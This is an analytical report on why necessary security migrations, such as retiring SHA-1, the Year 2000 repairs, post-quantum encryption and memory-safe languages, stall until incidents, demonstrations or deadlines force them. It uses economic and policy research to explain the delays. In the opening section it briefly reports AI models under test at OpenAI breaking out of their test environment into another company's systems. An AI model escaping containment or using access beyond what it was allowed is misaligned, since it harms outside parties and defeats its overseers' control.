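# Why known-necessary safeguards stall until an incident forces adoption

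## What a known-necessary safeguard is, and four cases of delay

A known-necessary safeguard is a protection that informed specialists agree organisations need and that those organisations could already adopt, though most have not. Computing has many examples. Researchers tend to publish weaknesses, sometimes decades before anyone exploits them, while much software keeps using the weak component. One organisation can seldom replace that component alone. A bank that installs a stronger encryption method, for example, gains little until its customers' browsers support the same method. Such a replacement across many interdependent organisations is usually called a migration.

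Migrations run late, and a common explanation is that organisations wait for a disaster. We can check that explanation against the dates of four migrations: the retirement of SHA-1, a formula that once protected the identity of websites; the Year 2000 repairs; the current move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers; and the slow replacement of programming languages that make a dangerous kind of error easy. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, met the same problem in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs that appeared weeks earlier.

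### Three tests

For a safeguard to be known-necessary, specialists must agree on the danger, but they can disagree about when it will strike. It has been clear since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor published the method, that a large enough quantum computer would break a standard encryption key. Experts still disagree about when that will happen. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), from Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reviews a yearly survey of experts. In the 2024 round, well over half saw at least a roughly even chance that a quantum computer would break such a key within fifteen years, but a good many did not.

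There must be a workable fix that an ordinary organisation can install. For thirty years after Shor's paper, nobody could offer banks and websites an agreed replacement, so their inaction in those years is not the kind of delay this report examines. The fix need not be perfect. In late 2026 the AI lab Anthropic published findings of weaknesses in the branch of mathematics behind the new encryption standards. The company said the findings had no practical consequences for today's systems, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) left the standards unchanged, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

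A safeguard stays in this category only while most of the organisations that face the danger lack it, and when it leaves depends on what one counts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that at most about four in ten websites supported the new encryption. Yet by June 2026 more than two-thirds of the browser traffic that reached Cloudflare's network used it, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). Both figures can be right, because a few large sites and hosting companies handle much of the traffic, while many small sites still lack the encryption.

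### Incidents, demonstrations and dates

A stalled migration can start moving after an incident, after a demonstration, or because of a date on the calendar.

An incident is an event in which the missing safeguard led to real harm or unauthorised access. An early example is the Morris worm of November 1988, a program that copied itself between machines, partly by exploiting a memory-handling error, and clogged thousands of computers on the early internet.

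A demonstration is a public proof by researchers, made without victims, that an attack or failure is possible. In 2014, researchers at Google published one called POODLE, an attack on an ageing method of encrypting web connections. Engineers officially abandoned the method, but according to Cloudflare, operators left it switched on to support old equipment and took years to turn it off.

A deadline can force action without an attacker or a researcher. Some deadlines are part of the problem itself, as 1 January 2000 was. Others exist only because someone with authority sets them. For example, an order that President Trump signed on 22 June 2026 gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most sensitive systems to the new encryption. Many dangers have no deadline. *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) compares the wave of software flaws that AI tools now uncover with the Year 2000 problem,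 but notes that this time nobody knows which systems are at fault or when time runs out.

A separate category is the near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or a last barrier. Google's Android engineers had one in 2025, when they caught a memory error in new code before its public release. Another protection would have made the error useless to an attacker anyway, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

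"Before disaster" here means before anyone is harmed, so a migration that follows a harmless demonstration still counts as early. This is harder to judge when harm can be delayed. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can decrypt them, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting them. No victim has come to light, so the move to new encryption counts as happening before harm, though messages that could later be exposed may already have been recorded.

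### The four migrations

**SHA-1.** A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital document called a certificate. A trusted issuer signs a short fingerprint of the certificate, computed with a formula called a hash function. SHA-1 is one such function. Anyone able to produce two documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint could pass off a forged certificate as real, so the web moved to a stronger family of hash functions, SHA-2.

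**The Year 2000 problem.** Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. A program with the wrong year could miscalculate a debt or stop working. Organisations had to find and correct such programs before 1 January 2000, and the effort was wide enough to have its own coordinating body under United Nations auspices, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000).

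**Post-quantum cryptography.** Secure connections rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time, but large quantum computers could. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these with problems that should be too hard for both. It consists of encryption, which keeps messages secret, and signatures, which prove who sent them. Organisations can adopt the two separately.

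**Memory-safe languages.** Programmers using C and C++ are largely responsible for keeping track of what each part of the computer's memory holds. A mistake can let an attacker read secrets or take over the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes by design, and the migration consists mainly of writing new code in them.

### When the danger was known and when adoption followed

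The table splits the post-quantum move in two, because its halves are at very different stages.

| Migration | Danger known | Fix available | Most adoption | Did harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 to SHA-2 in web certificates | 2005 | 2002 | By December 2015 | No known case |
| Year 2000 repairs | 1970s | From the start | By the end of 1999 | No |
| Post-quantum encryption | 1994 | August 2024 | October 2025, by traffic on Cloudflare's network | No known case, though stored messages are at risk |
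| Post-quantum signatures | 1994 | Standards in August 2024; web certificates expected in 2027 | Not yet | No known case |
| Memory-safe languages | 1988 at the latest | 2015 for low-level software | Not yet | Yes, from 1988 |

The SHA-1 dates are the firmest. Google's browser team wrote on the Chromium Blog (2014) that SHA-1 had been known since at least 2005 to be considerably weaker than intended. A replacement already existed by then, as SHA-2 had been a US government standard for three years. Browser makers and certificate issuers formally discouraged SHA-1 in 2011. The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body, cited a count in which 84.1 per cent of the top 200,000 sites supported SHA-2 in December 2015. Sites could support SHA-2 without abandoning SHA-1, but SHA-1 use was also falling. *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*, a guide from the certificate vendor AffirmTrust, puts SHA-1's share at 2.5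 per cent of the certificates found online in November 2016.

The case is useful because most websites had moved off SHA-1 before anyone had publicly produced two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. In *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, Whalley (2016) set out Google's plan to remove SHA-1 certificates from its Chrome browser around the end of January 2017. Researchers announced the first matching pair of files on 23 February 2017, according to the trade site Netimperative. Whalley did cite research that pointed to an imminent attack, so websites had more than the theory from 2005 to act on.

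The starting date is less exact for the Year 2000 problem. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned of it in print in the 1970s, and the simplest remedy, storing years as four digits, was available all along. Washington took notice much later. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records that two senators asked six financial regulators early in 1997 how ready their industries were, and that the replies raised serious doubts. With ten months left, the committee was still complaining that company boards saw the problem as purely technical. In a letter of 24 February 1999, the committee's leaders told colleagues that they could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000. Their final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), was subtitled "Crisis Averted".

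The quiet New Year's Day could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was smaller than people had warned. Dash credits the repairs. The table entry is "No" either way, because organisations did the work before any disaster.

Post-quantum encryption has spread fastest of the four, counting from when the fix became available. The US standards institute, NIST, opened a public competition in 2016, received 82 proposals and published the first three standards in August 2024. Fourteen months later, more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare used the new encryption. By December 2026 the share was 73 per cent, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Both shares are for Cloudflare's network alone, and the company has promoted the change for years.

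Signatures lag far behind because they are bulkier and because certificate issuers, browsers and servers all have to change together. Cloudflare wrote in June 2026 that this half of the migration had "only just begun", and it did not expect broad support before 2027. In December Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for finishing both halves up from 2029 to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated. The day before, US agencies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others responded with a joint call to migrate as soon as possible, which Nolan (2026) describes in *'This isn't over'*. At that point nobody had reported a break-in, and the agencies had not said what the discoveries were.

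Memory safety differs from the other cases. The harm from memory errors was clear by 1988, and the errors have persisted. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* reports that they have been the leading source of security flaws in Android, Google's phone operating system, since its first release. The table dates the fix to 2015, when the first stable version of Rust came out, though that date is debatable. Memory-safe languages such as Java are older, but they do not give programmers the close control of the machine that the lowest layers of an operating system need, as Rust does. Android is among the projects furthest along in adopting memory-safe languages. In 2025 its developers added slightly more Rust than C++, and memory errors fell below a fifth of its security flaws for the first time. Much of the world's low-level software is still in C and C++.

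### The claim that safeguards wait for an incident

The strict form of the claim is that organisations will not widely adopt a known-necessary safeguard until its absence has hurt someone. The SHA-1 and Year 2000 migrations are counterexamples, and so is post-quantum encryption, unless someone turns out to have been reading stored messages already. Memory safety is a counterexample to a different belief that often accompanies the claim, that an incident is enough to force adoption. The Morris worm came 27 years before Rust's first stable version, and even after later attacks the move to memory-safe languages is incomplete.

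The four migrations in the table cannot refute the weaker claim that incidents are the usual trigger for adoption. They are not a random sample, and all of them come from computing, where researchers can often show that an attack works without hurting anyone. Three of them also had either a fixed date or a few companies able to make the change for everybody else, which many safeguards lack. Even the migrations that happened before the harm did were slow. SHA-1 stayed in wide use for about a decade after specialists knew it was weak, although its replacement was ready the whole time.

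Examples collected from memory will also include too many disasters, which can make incidents seem more important to the adoption of safeguards than they are. People remember the reform that followed a breach because the breach made news, but a migration that finishes in time leaves little to remember. Some people will even conclude that the migration was unnecessary, as Dash says many did after the Year 2000 repairs.

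## Why waiting can pay for each organisation

Carelessness explains some delays like the one over SHA-1. But an organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits correctly and decide to wait, because it pays the full cost of a safeguard and suffers only part of the harm that the safeguard prevents.

### Whose loss counts

A hypothetical firm stores other people's records. A safeguard would cost it $3 million a year and remove a 5 per cent yearly chance of a break-in that does $100 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $5 million a year. For society as a whole, the safeguard is worth its cost.

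The firm bears only 20 per cent of the damage, most of which falls on the customers whose records leak and the banks that refund the fraud. Its own expected loss is $1 million a year, so the safeguard would cost the firm three times what it would save, and a manager who turns it down is serving the owners well.

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. The firm's choice changes if the externality shrinks, if the firm decides the danger is greater than it thought, or if someone makes it expensive to go without the safeguard.

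| Situation | Yearly chance of a break-in, as the firm judges it | Firm's expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Does the $3 million safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $1 million | No |
| After an incident | 20% | $4 million | Yes |
| With a yearly fine of $2.5 million for going without | 5% | $3.5 million | Yes |
| If the firm bore the whole loss | 5% | $5 million | Yes |

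In the second row, the incident changes the firm's decision only by raising its estimate of the danger. The true chance may have been 5 per cent all along, in which case the firm is now overreacting, though its overreaction happens to be what society needed. The fine can change the decision without a victim or a new estimate of the danger, but only if the firm expects to pay it. If inspectors would catch the firm less than four times in five, the expected fine drops below $2 million and refusing is again the firm's better choice.

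Executives seem to reason in much this way. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior finance and security executives for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. They found that the executives gave externalities little or no weight when deciding on security spending. They also examined four companies that had suffered large breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. Major breaches often cut earnings in the year they happened, but the long-term effect, for instance on share performance, was usually insignificant. Four companies are too few to prove much, and a smaller firm might not have recovered so easily.

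Software makers are even further removed from the damage. In *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Part 1/4)*, an essay written with AI assistance, the pseudonymous security practitioner vtrandy (2026) blames the standard licence, which supplies software "as is" and disclaims liability for its faults. One example is Mirai, a malicious program that infected more than 600,000 household devices because their makers had shipped whole product lines with the same password. Giving each device its own password would have cost the makers money to prevent harm to other people.

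The essay also reports that nine of ten security problems on a list from 2001 still cause break-ins. The count relies on the writer's own classification, and problems can persist because they are technically hard to solve. But the one clear improvement, in default passwords, supports the argument about incentives, since the essay attributes it to regulators and the makers' fear for their reputations.

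### How much protection is worth buying

The example treated the safeguard as all or nothing, but a firm can often choose how much to spend. The best-known analysis of that choice is Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002).

They start with something worth protecting, such as a customer list. An attack on it comes with probability t, and a successful attack costs the firm an amount λ. A firm can do little about its attackers, so Gordon and Loeb hold t fixed and write L for the product tλ. The firm's present defences leave a chance v that an attack succeeds, which they call the vulnerability. If the firm spends a further amount z on security, that chance falls to S(z, v). The expected net benefit of the spending is then:

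ENBIS(z) = [v − S(z, v)] L − z

The term in brackets is the drop in the chance of a breach. Multiplying it by L gives the loss the firm can expect to avoid, and subtracting z deducts the cost. Each further dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the last, so the firm should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

That point depends on how fast the chance of a breach falls as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb analysed two families of curves, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how productive security spending is. For both families, they proved that the best level of spending, z, is always below (1/e)vL, or about 37 per cent of the loss a firm expects without new protection.

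The best amount is often well below that limit. In the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001, a vulnerability of one half and L of $400,000, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best spending is $41,421, about a fifth of that loss. This spending cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50 to about 35 per cent, and the firm knowingly accepts the remaining risk. With a vulnerability of a quarter or less, it would do best to spend nothing.

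These amounts count only the firm's own loss. If that $400,000 is a fifth of the total, as in the earlier example, L for society is $2 million. The best amount to spend then rises to about $216,000, five times what the firm will choose.

Under the second family of curves, the most exposed systems may not be worth protecting. With the same α and L, spending pays only when the vulnerability lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, a modest sum hardly helps. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to keep the planned sale of one of its businesses secret when so many people know of it that watching them all would cost too much. An organisation with a badly neglected computer system could reason the same way and decide not to fix it, even though that system most needs work.

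The 37 per cent limit is not a valid test for every safeguard. The safeguard in the first example cost 60 per cent of society's expected loss and was still worth buying. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost, and they note that a large enough fixed cost breaks the limit. Many known-necessary safeguards cannot be bought in small amounts. A website, for example, either presents a SHA-2 certificate or does not. Gordon and Loeb also left open whether the limit holds for every plausible curve, and mathematicians have since generalised the model. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why sensible firms stay partly exposed than for deciding whether a firm should join a migration.

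### What a firm gains by waiting

In Gordon and Loeb's model everything happens at one moment, so a firm cannot put the decision off. They and William Lucyshyn dropped that restriction in 2003. In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Gordon (2007) summarised the argument that it is often best to defer some security spending because its benefits are so hard to estimate. The reasoning comes from finance, where an option is a right, without a duty, to buy something later. A firm that has not yet paid for a safeguard holds something similar, which economists call a real option, and gives it up when it pays.

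An example shows what the option to wait can be worth. A firm can pay $10 million once to end a risk that will otherwise last ten years. Each year, the chance of losing $20 million is either 1 per cent or 11 per cent, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. For simplicity, a dollar next year counts the same as a dollar today.

- **Adopt now.** The firm pays $10 million and the risk is gone.
- **Never adopt.** The average chance is 6 per cent, so the expected loss is $1.2 million a year, or $12 million over ten years.
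- **Wait a year, learn the true chance, then decide.** The first year carries an expected loss of $1.2 million. If the chance turns out to be 11 per cent, the other nine years would cost $19.8 million, so the firm pays the $10 million. If it is 1 per cent, they would cost $1.8 million, so the firm never buys. The average of $10 million and $1.8 million is $5.9 million, and the total is $7.1 million.

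If the firm had to choose between adopting now and never adopting, it should adopt now. If it can also wait, waiting is the best option, worth $2.9 million more than adopting now. The gain comes from the half of cases in which the danger is small and the firm avoids spending $10 million needlessly. The example leaves out falling prices, which would give the firm another reason to wait.

The four companies that Gordon and colleagues studied behaved as this reasoning predicts. After a large breach, they raised their security spending immediately and significantly, which the researchers describe as consistent with the wait-and-see approach. But a breached company also has angry customers and legislators to satisfy, and often new executives, so it may spend more regardless of what it has learned about the odds of a breach. The study included no similar companies that had escaped a breach, so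 it cannot separate these explanations.

### When waiting stops paying

The example depends on the firm learning the true chance of a loss within a year, and it is not obvious how it would. The firm would learn very little from its own experience. A year without a loss is 99 per cent likely if the danger is small and 89 per cent likely if it is large, so a quiet year lowers the odds of the large danger only from 50 per cent to about 47. At those odds, the nine remaining years still carry an expected loss of $10.3 million, and the $10 million fix is still worth buying. A loss in the first year would make the case for buying stronger. The firm therefore buys the fix in either case, and waiting a year adds $1.2 million in expected losses without changing its decision.

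So a firm has to get the useful information from outside, mostly from what happens to other firms. If they are all waiting to learn from one another's incidents, one of them has to suffer an incident first. Firms could share what they know instead, and in a model by Gordon and colleagues, sharing makes firms more likely to invest before a breach. But Gordon had warned the subcommittee that members of information-sharing groups tend to share a little and hope to learn a lot. Where a demonstration is possible, researchers can provide the same information without a victim.

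The reasoning also fails when the firm could not survive the loss. The $7.1 million is an average, which is a fair guide only for a firm that can absorb the bad outcomes. If a $20 million loss would close the firm, waiting a year means accepting a 6 per cent chance of closure, after which there is no later decision to improve. Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. Limited liability adds to the problem. The owners of a firm worth $15 million can lose only $15 million, even if the damage reaches a billion, so the larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of it they take into account.

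Waiting can also leave too little time to install the fix. Suppose a danger does not exist yet, but will cost a firm an expected $2.2 million a year from the day it begins. A firm that can install the fix overnight loses nothing by waiting until that day. A firm that needs five years and waits until then will face $11 million in expected losses before the fix is in place. Planners of the move to post-quantum cryptography use Mosca's inequality to check for this risk. The earlier example does not show this problem, because the danger there is already present and stays the same every year, so starting early cannot get ahead of it.

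### Why nobody wants to be first

In a migration, unlike the cases so far, a firm's gain also depends on who else has moved. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, studied this for internet protocols, the shared rules by which computers communicate. In their model, each user pays a fixed cost to adopt a protocol and gets a benefit that never shrinks as others join. If the benefit to the first few is smaller than the cost, nobody begins, even though a large group would gain by moving together. They call this the bootstrapping problem.

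Suppose ten firms exchange messages, and each can install a system that proves who sent a message. The system costs a firm $3.5 million and brings it $1 million for every other firm that has it. The first adopter spends $3.5 million and gets nothing. If all ten adopt, each gets $9 million, a net gain of $5.5 million. Once four firms have adopted, a fifth gains $4 million for its $3.5 million, and the others follow without any persuasion. When the fifth joins, the first four also come out ahead, since each now has four partners.

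Real benefits may not grow in a straight line. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, since the last partners to join usually matter less than the first. The tipping point comes earlier on that curve, but a gap at the start can remain.

A system for proving who sent a message creates a further problem for its adopters. Bob has installed the system and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything, but it may be genuine if she has not adopted the system, and Bob does not know whether she has. If he accepts unsigned messages, he loses most of the protection, but if he rejects them, he is cut off from everybody who has not adopted. If rejection costs each firm in the example $500,000 for every firm that has not adopted, the tipping point rises from four firms to six. A trustworthy way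 to find out who has adopted would solve Bob's problem, and Ozment and Schechter hoped that signed entries in the internet's address directory would provide one.

Their case studies suggest that protocols spread most easily when an organisation can benefit from them alone. Secure Shell, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, succeeded because companies used it mainly to reach their own machines and could switch all their staff at once. HTTPS, which protects web pages, needed outsiders to adopt it too. Online merchants did so because credit card companies required it, but too few others followed for adoption to sustain itself. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, against 40 million registered .com names.

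The example of the ten firms is a coordination problem. Every firm wants to adopt if the others do, so a common date they all believe in is enough. A firm that expects the other nine to switch on 1 March gains $5.5 million by switching too and nothing by staying out. No punishment is needed, but someone has to choose the date and convince people that it is real. If agreement among all ten is too difficult, a rule that binds only four of them will do.

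### When the first mover loses business

Other safeguards put a firm at a competitive disadvantage if it adopts them alone, so setting a date achieves little by itself. Suppose two rivals each earn $10 million a year, and a safeguard costs $2 million to adopt. Customers cannot see the safeguard but do notice that the product has become slower or more expensive, so a firm that adopts it alone loses $3 million of business to the other. Each adoption makes the whole industry safer, which is worth $2 million to each firm.

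| | The rival adopts | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm adopts** | $12 million | $7 million |
| **The firm does not** | $15 million | $10 million |

Each firm would earn $12 million if both adopted the safeguard and $10 million if neither did. But whatever its rival does, a firm earns $3 million more by going without the safeguard, so neither adopts it and both stay at $10 million. Setting a common date does not help, because each firm does best by promising to meet it and then letting the rival go first. A penalty of more than $3 million for going without the safeguard would make adoption the better choice whatever the rival does.

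Ozment and Schechter foresaw a mild case of this in the market for internet addresses. They wrote that if the companies that run the directory charged more for addresses with the new protection, some customers would choose the cheaper unprotected ones. Many people also describe competition between AI labs as a race of this kind.

One can tell a coordination problem from a race by asking what a firm would do if it were certain that all the others had adopted. In a coordination problem it would adopt too, while in a race it would hold back and take their customers. A firm may also hold back without any rivalry, because the others' safeguards have already made it safer. Gordon and colleagues point out that one firm's security spending can weaken its neighbours' reasons to spend. Many migrations mix these motives, and a firm that only wants to save money has good reason to say that it is waiting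 for everyone else.

### Nobody gets credit for prevention

Even when a safeguard would pay for the firm, the people inside it may not act, partly because the benefit is hard to measure. Revenue from a new product is easy to count, while good security prevents losses, and as Gordon told the subcommittee, the better the security, the fewer losses an organisation will see. Managers also prefer projects that raise revenue to projects that cut costs, because the stock market rewards growth. Gordon and colleagues add that spending to comply with a law is easier to defend, since the penalty for not spending is usually a known amount. A firm may therefore be more willing to spend to avoid a fine of $2.5 million than to avoid an expected loss of the same size.

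*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) traces how this works over time, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. Its title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. When output falls short, a manager can have people work harder or improve the process. Improvement takes time to show results, while skipping maintenance raises output at once and does visible damage only after what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". Output then falls, the pressure rises, and people skip more maintenance. They call this the capability trap.

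Managers caught in the trap find it hard to see. In one of Repenning and Sterman's illustrations, a manager demands more effort and gets the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each worker. Two of those hours come from harder work, and four come from training and maintenance that workers have quietly dropped. The manager credits all six to the pressure and applies more next time. The company also promotes the people who rescue troubled projects at the last minute, and they then promote others like themselves.

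None of these case studies concerned computer security, but postponing a software update is much like skipping maintenance. It saves time today, and usually nothing bad happens for a while. A security team that spends a year replacing a weak component delays other people's projects and can't point to an incident it prevented. Niels Provos, who has worked on software flaws for thirty years, writes in *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) that most security chiefs already know what they should build but lack money, engineers and the attention of senior executives. He adds that when an incident comes, the security chief is the person named in the report on it.

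Provos's main example is logging in with a physical device that proves who the user is, instead of a password that a thief can trick someone into revealing. Google began using this internally around 2010 and has since reported no successful theft of an employee's login by such tricks. Most large companies still rely on passwords, because replacing them disrupts every older system built around them. Google is a capable company, but it too acted after an incident, a hacking campaign called Operation Aurora that had reached its network. Provos thinks AI has now removed much of the cost, since one engineer with AI help can do work that used to need several senior specialists. If so, some safeguards will become worth buying even if the danger stays the same. In the first example, that would happen once the price fell below $1 million a year.

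Cost and credit still do not explain everything, because people are slow to take up prevention even when they would benefit themselves. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), which concerns addiction prevention, Everett Rogers defined a preventive innovation as one that usually requires action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and argued that such innovations spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives the everyday examples of a low-salt diet, a burglar alarm and flood insurance. These are choices by individuals and households, but the findings of Repenning and Sterman suggest that companies often do no better.

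Seat belts were slow to catch on even though unbelted drivers suffer the worst of a crash themselves and buckling up takes a few seconds. Gordon and colleagues use them to illustrate externalities, since hospitals and taxpayers bear part of the cost when an unbelted driver crashes. By their account, incentives alone failed to get most people to buy cars with belts, let alone wear them, and it took laws on both carmakers and drivers to change that.

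## What an incident changes that a warning does not

In the last section's calculation, a break-in changed a firm's decision only by raising its estimate of the danger, which a convincing warning can do too. But an incident also brings an identifiable victim, someone to blame, money, and a short period in which legislators will pass rules they had ignored before.

The victim matters because people respond more strongly to one person than to a large number. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic report an experiment in which people gave more than twice as much to help a named hungry girl as to help millions of hungry people described only in statistics. A warning about a weak component is at a further disadvantage because nobody can yet say who the victims will be.

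### Why rules pass after a disaster

In *After Disaster*, Birkland uses the political science term "focusing event" for sudden disasters that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. He compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the US government's agenda. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly separately. Officials and the public notice problems. Specialists work out solutions, often for years and with no crisis in mind. The political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. Change becomes likely when the streams meet, and that moment is the policy window. Windows close quickly, so a proposal has to be ready before one opens.

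When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for more than a decade without passing a comprehensive law. The accident created an opportunity to pass one, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. Officials had been proposing double hulls since the 1970s, so legislators had a worked-out measure to vote for.

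Like the double hull, a known-necessary safeguard is an existing solution that lacks attention or political support. An incident can bring both, but not reliably. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, cautions that these events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

### Voters reward relief, not preparedness

Politicians could act before a disaster if voters gave them a reason to. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters do. For nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, they combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each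 county with itself across elections, so that its lasting loyalty to one party would not distort the result, and adjusted for national swings.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.8 percentage points where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, when a president could easily have claimed the credit.

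Yet preparedness was very good value. In the same data, a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next by about 0.1 per cent. Because damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending over two cycles came to only $670 million, each extra dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated a total of about $15 once savings in later years were included, assuming 4 per cent interest and defences that wear out at 6 per cent a year.

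The figure is an average, and they point out that the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. But even a third of the estimate would be $5 saved per dollar spent.

Government budgets followed the votes. From 1985 to 2004 Washington spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that public criticism was one reason. After the California earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics attacked the government for failing to help victims, and the money that the disasters brought went to the response.

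It is less clear that voters simply undervalue prevention. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris won no votes either. So voters may be rewarding direct payments, whether these come before or after a disaster. The data cannot settle this, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals.

There is also slight evidence that preparedness may win votes if people can see it. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare with local businesses. Relative to 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 per cent better in those counties in 2000 than elsewhere, though the communities may have differed from the rest in other ways.

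### What people learn from near misses

A firm ought to be able to learn from a near miss what it would learn from an incident, with almost none of the damage. The firm in the last section did not know whether its yearly chance of a loss was 1 or 11 per cent, and thought the two equally likely. Suppose that every loss starts with an intrusion and that the firm's last barrier stops half of all intrusions. A stopped intrusion is then as likely as a loss, so its yearly chance is also either 1 or 11 per cent. Either event should therefore raise the firm's confidence that the higher figure is right from 50 per cent to about 92.

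In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got ratings similar to those of the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed was rated clearly differently. This suggests that blame depends on the outcome, so a manager who takes a risk and gets lucky has little reason to take less risk next time.

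In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, giving managers better statistics may not be enough.

In later experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, described in a press release on Newswise, people who had escaped flood damage by luck chose less flood insurance than people without that experience, and some chose none. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as the public. Both groups were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had escaped harm by luck the last time.

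Whether a near miss makes people complacent or careful depends on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen then underestimate the danger. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people who see it as a disaster that almost happened feel vulnerable and are more likely to take precautions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined this difference in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, and Schneier (2015) brought the work to readers in computer security in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

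People take more precautions after a near miss that did visible damage than after a harmless one. In the hurricane experiments in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who heard of a harmless near miss took less protective action than those who heard of one with obvious bad effects, and less than those who heard of no near miss. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic, but no more willing to take risks in general.

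Most of this evidence comes from choices about imagined situations, and the evidence from real behaviour is more mixed. Dillon cites a study of two 1996 hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Fran approached.

Airlines seem to follow the experimental pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airline data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of danger. So a serious organisation can learn without a crash if the event is alarming enough. This helps explain why a demonstration can move people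 whom a technical paper did not.

### MD5: four years of warnings, then a forgery

MD5 is an older hash function than SHA-1, and certificate issuers used it for the same job. The warnings about it, the demonstration and the incident came years apart, so their effects can be compared.

In 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang presented two different inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint, a pair known as a collision. A year later researchers built two certificates with a shared fingerprint, but both had to carry the same identity, so a forger could do little with them. By 2007 Marc Stevens had developed a method that allowed the identities to differ.

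Some issuers kept using MD5 despite the warnings. In *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008), Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues collected about 30,000 certificates from issuers trusted by Firefox and found that about 9,000 relied on MD5. Six issuers had used it that year, and one brand, RapidSSL, accounted for 97 per cent of the MD5 certificates.

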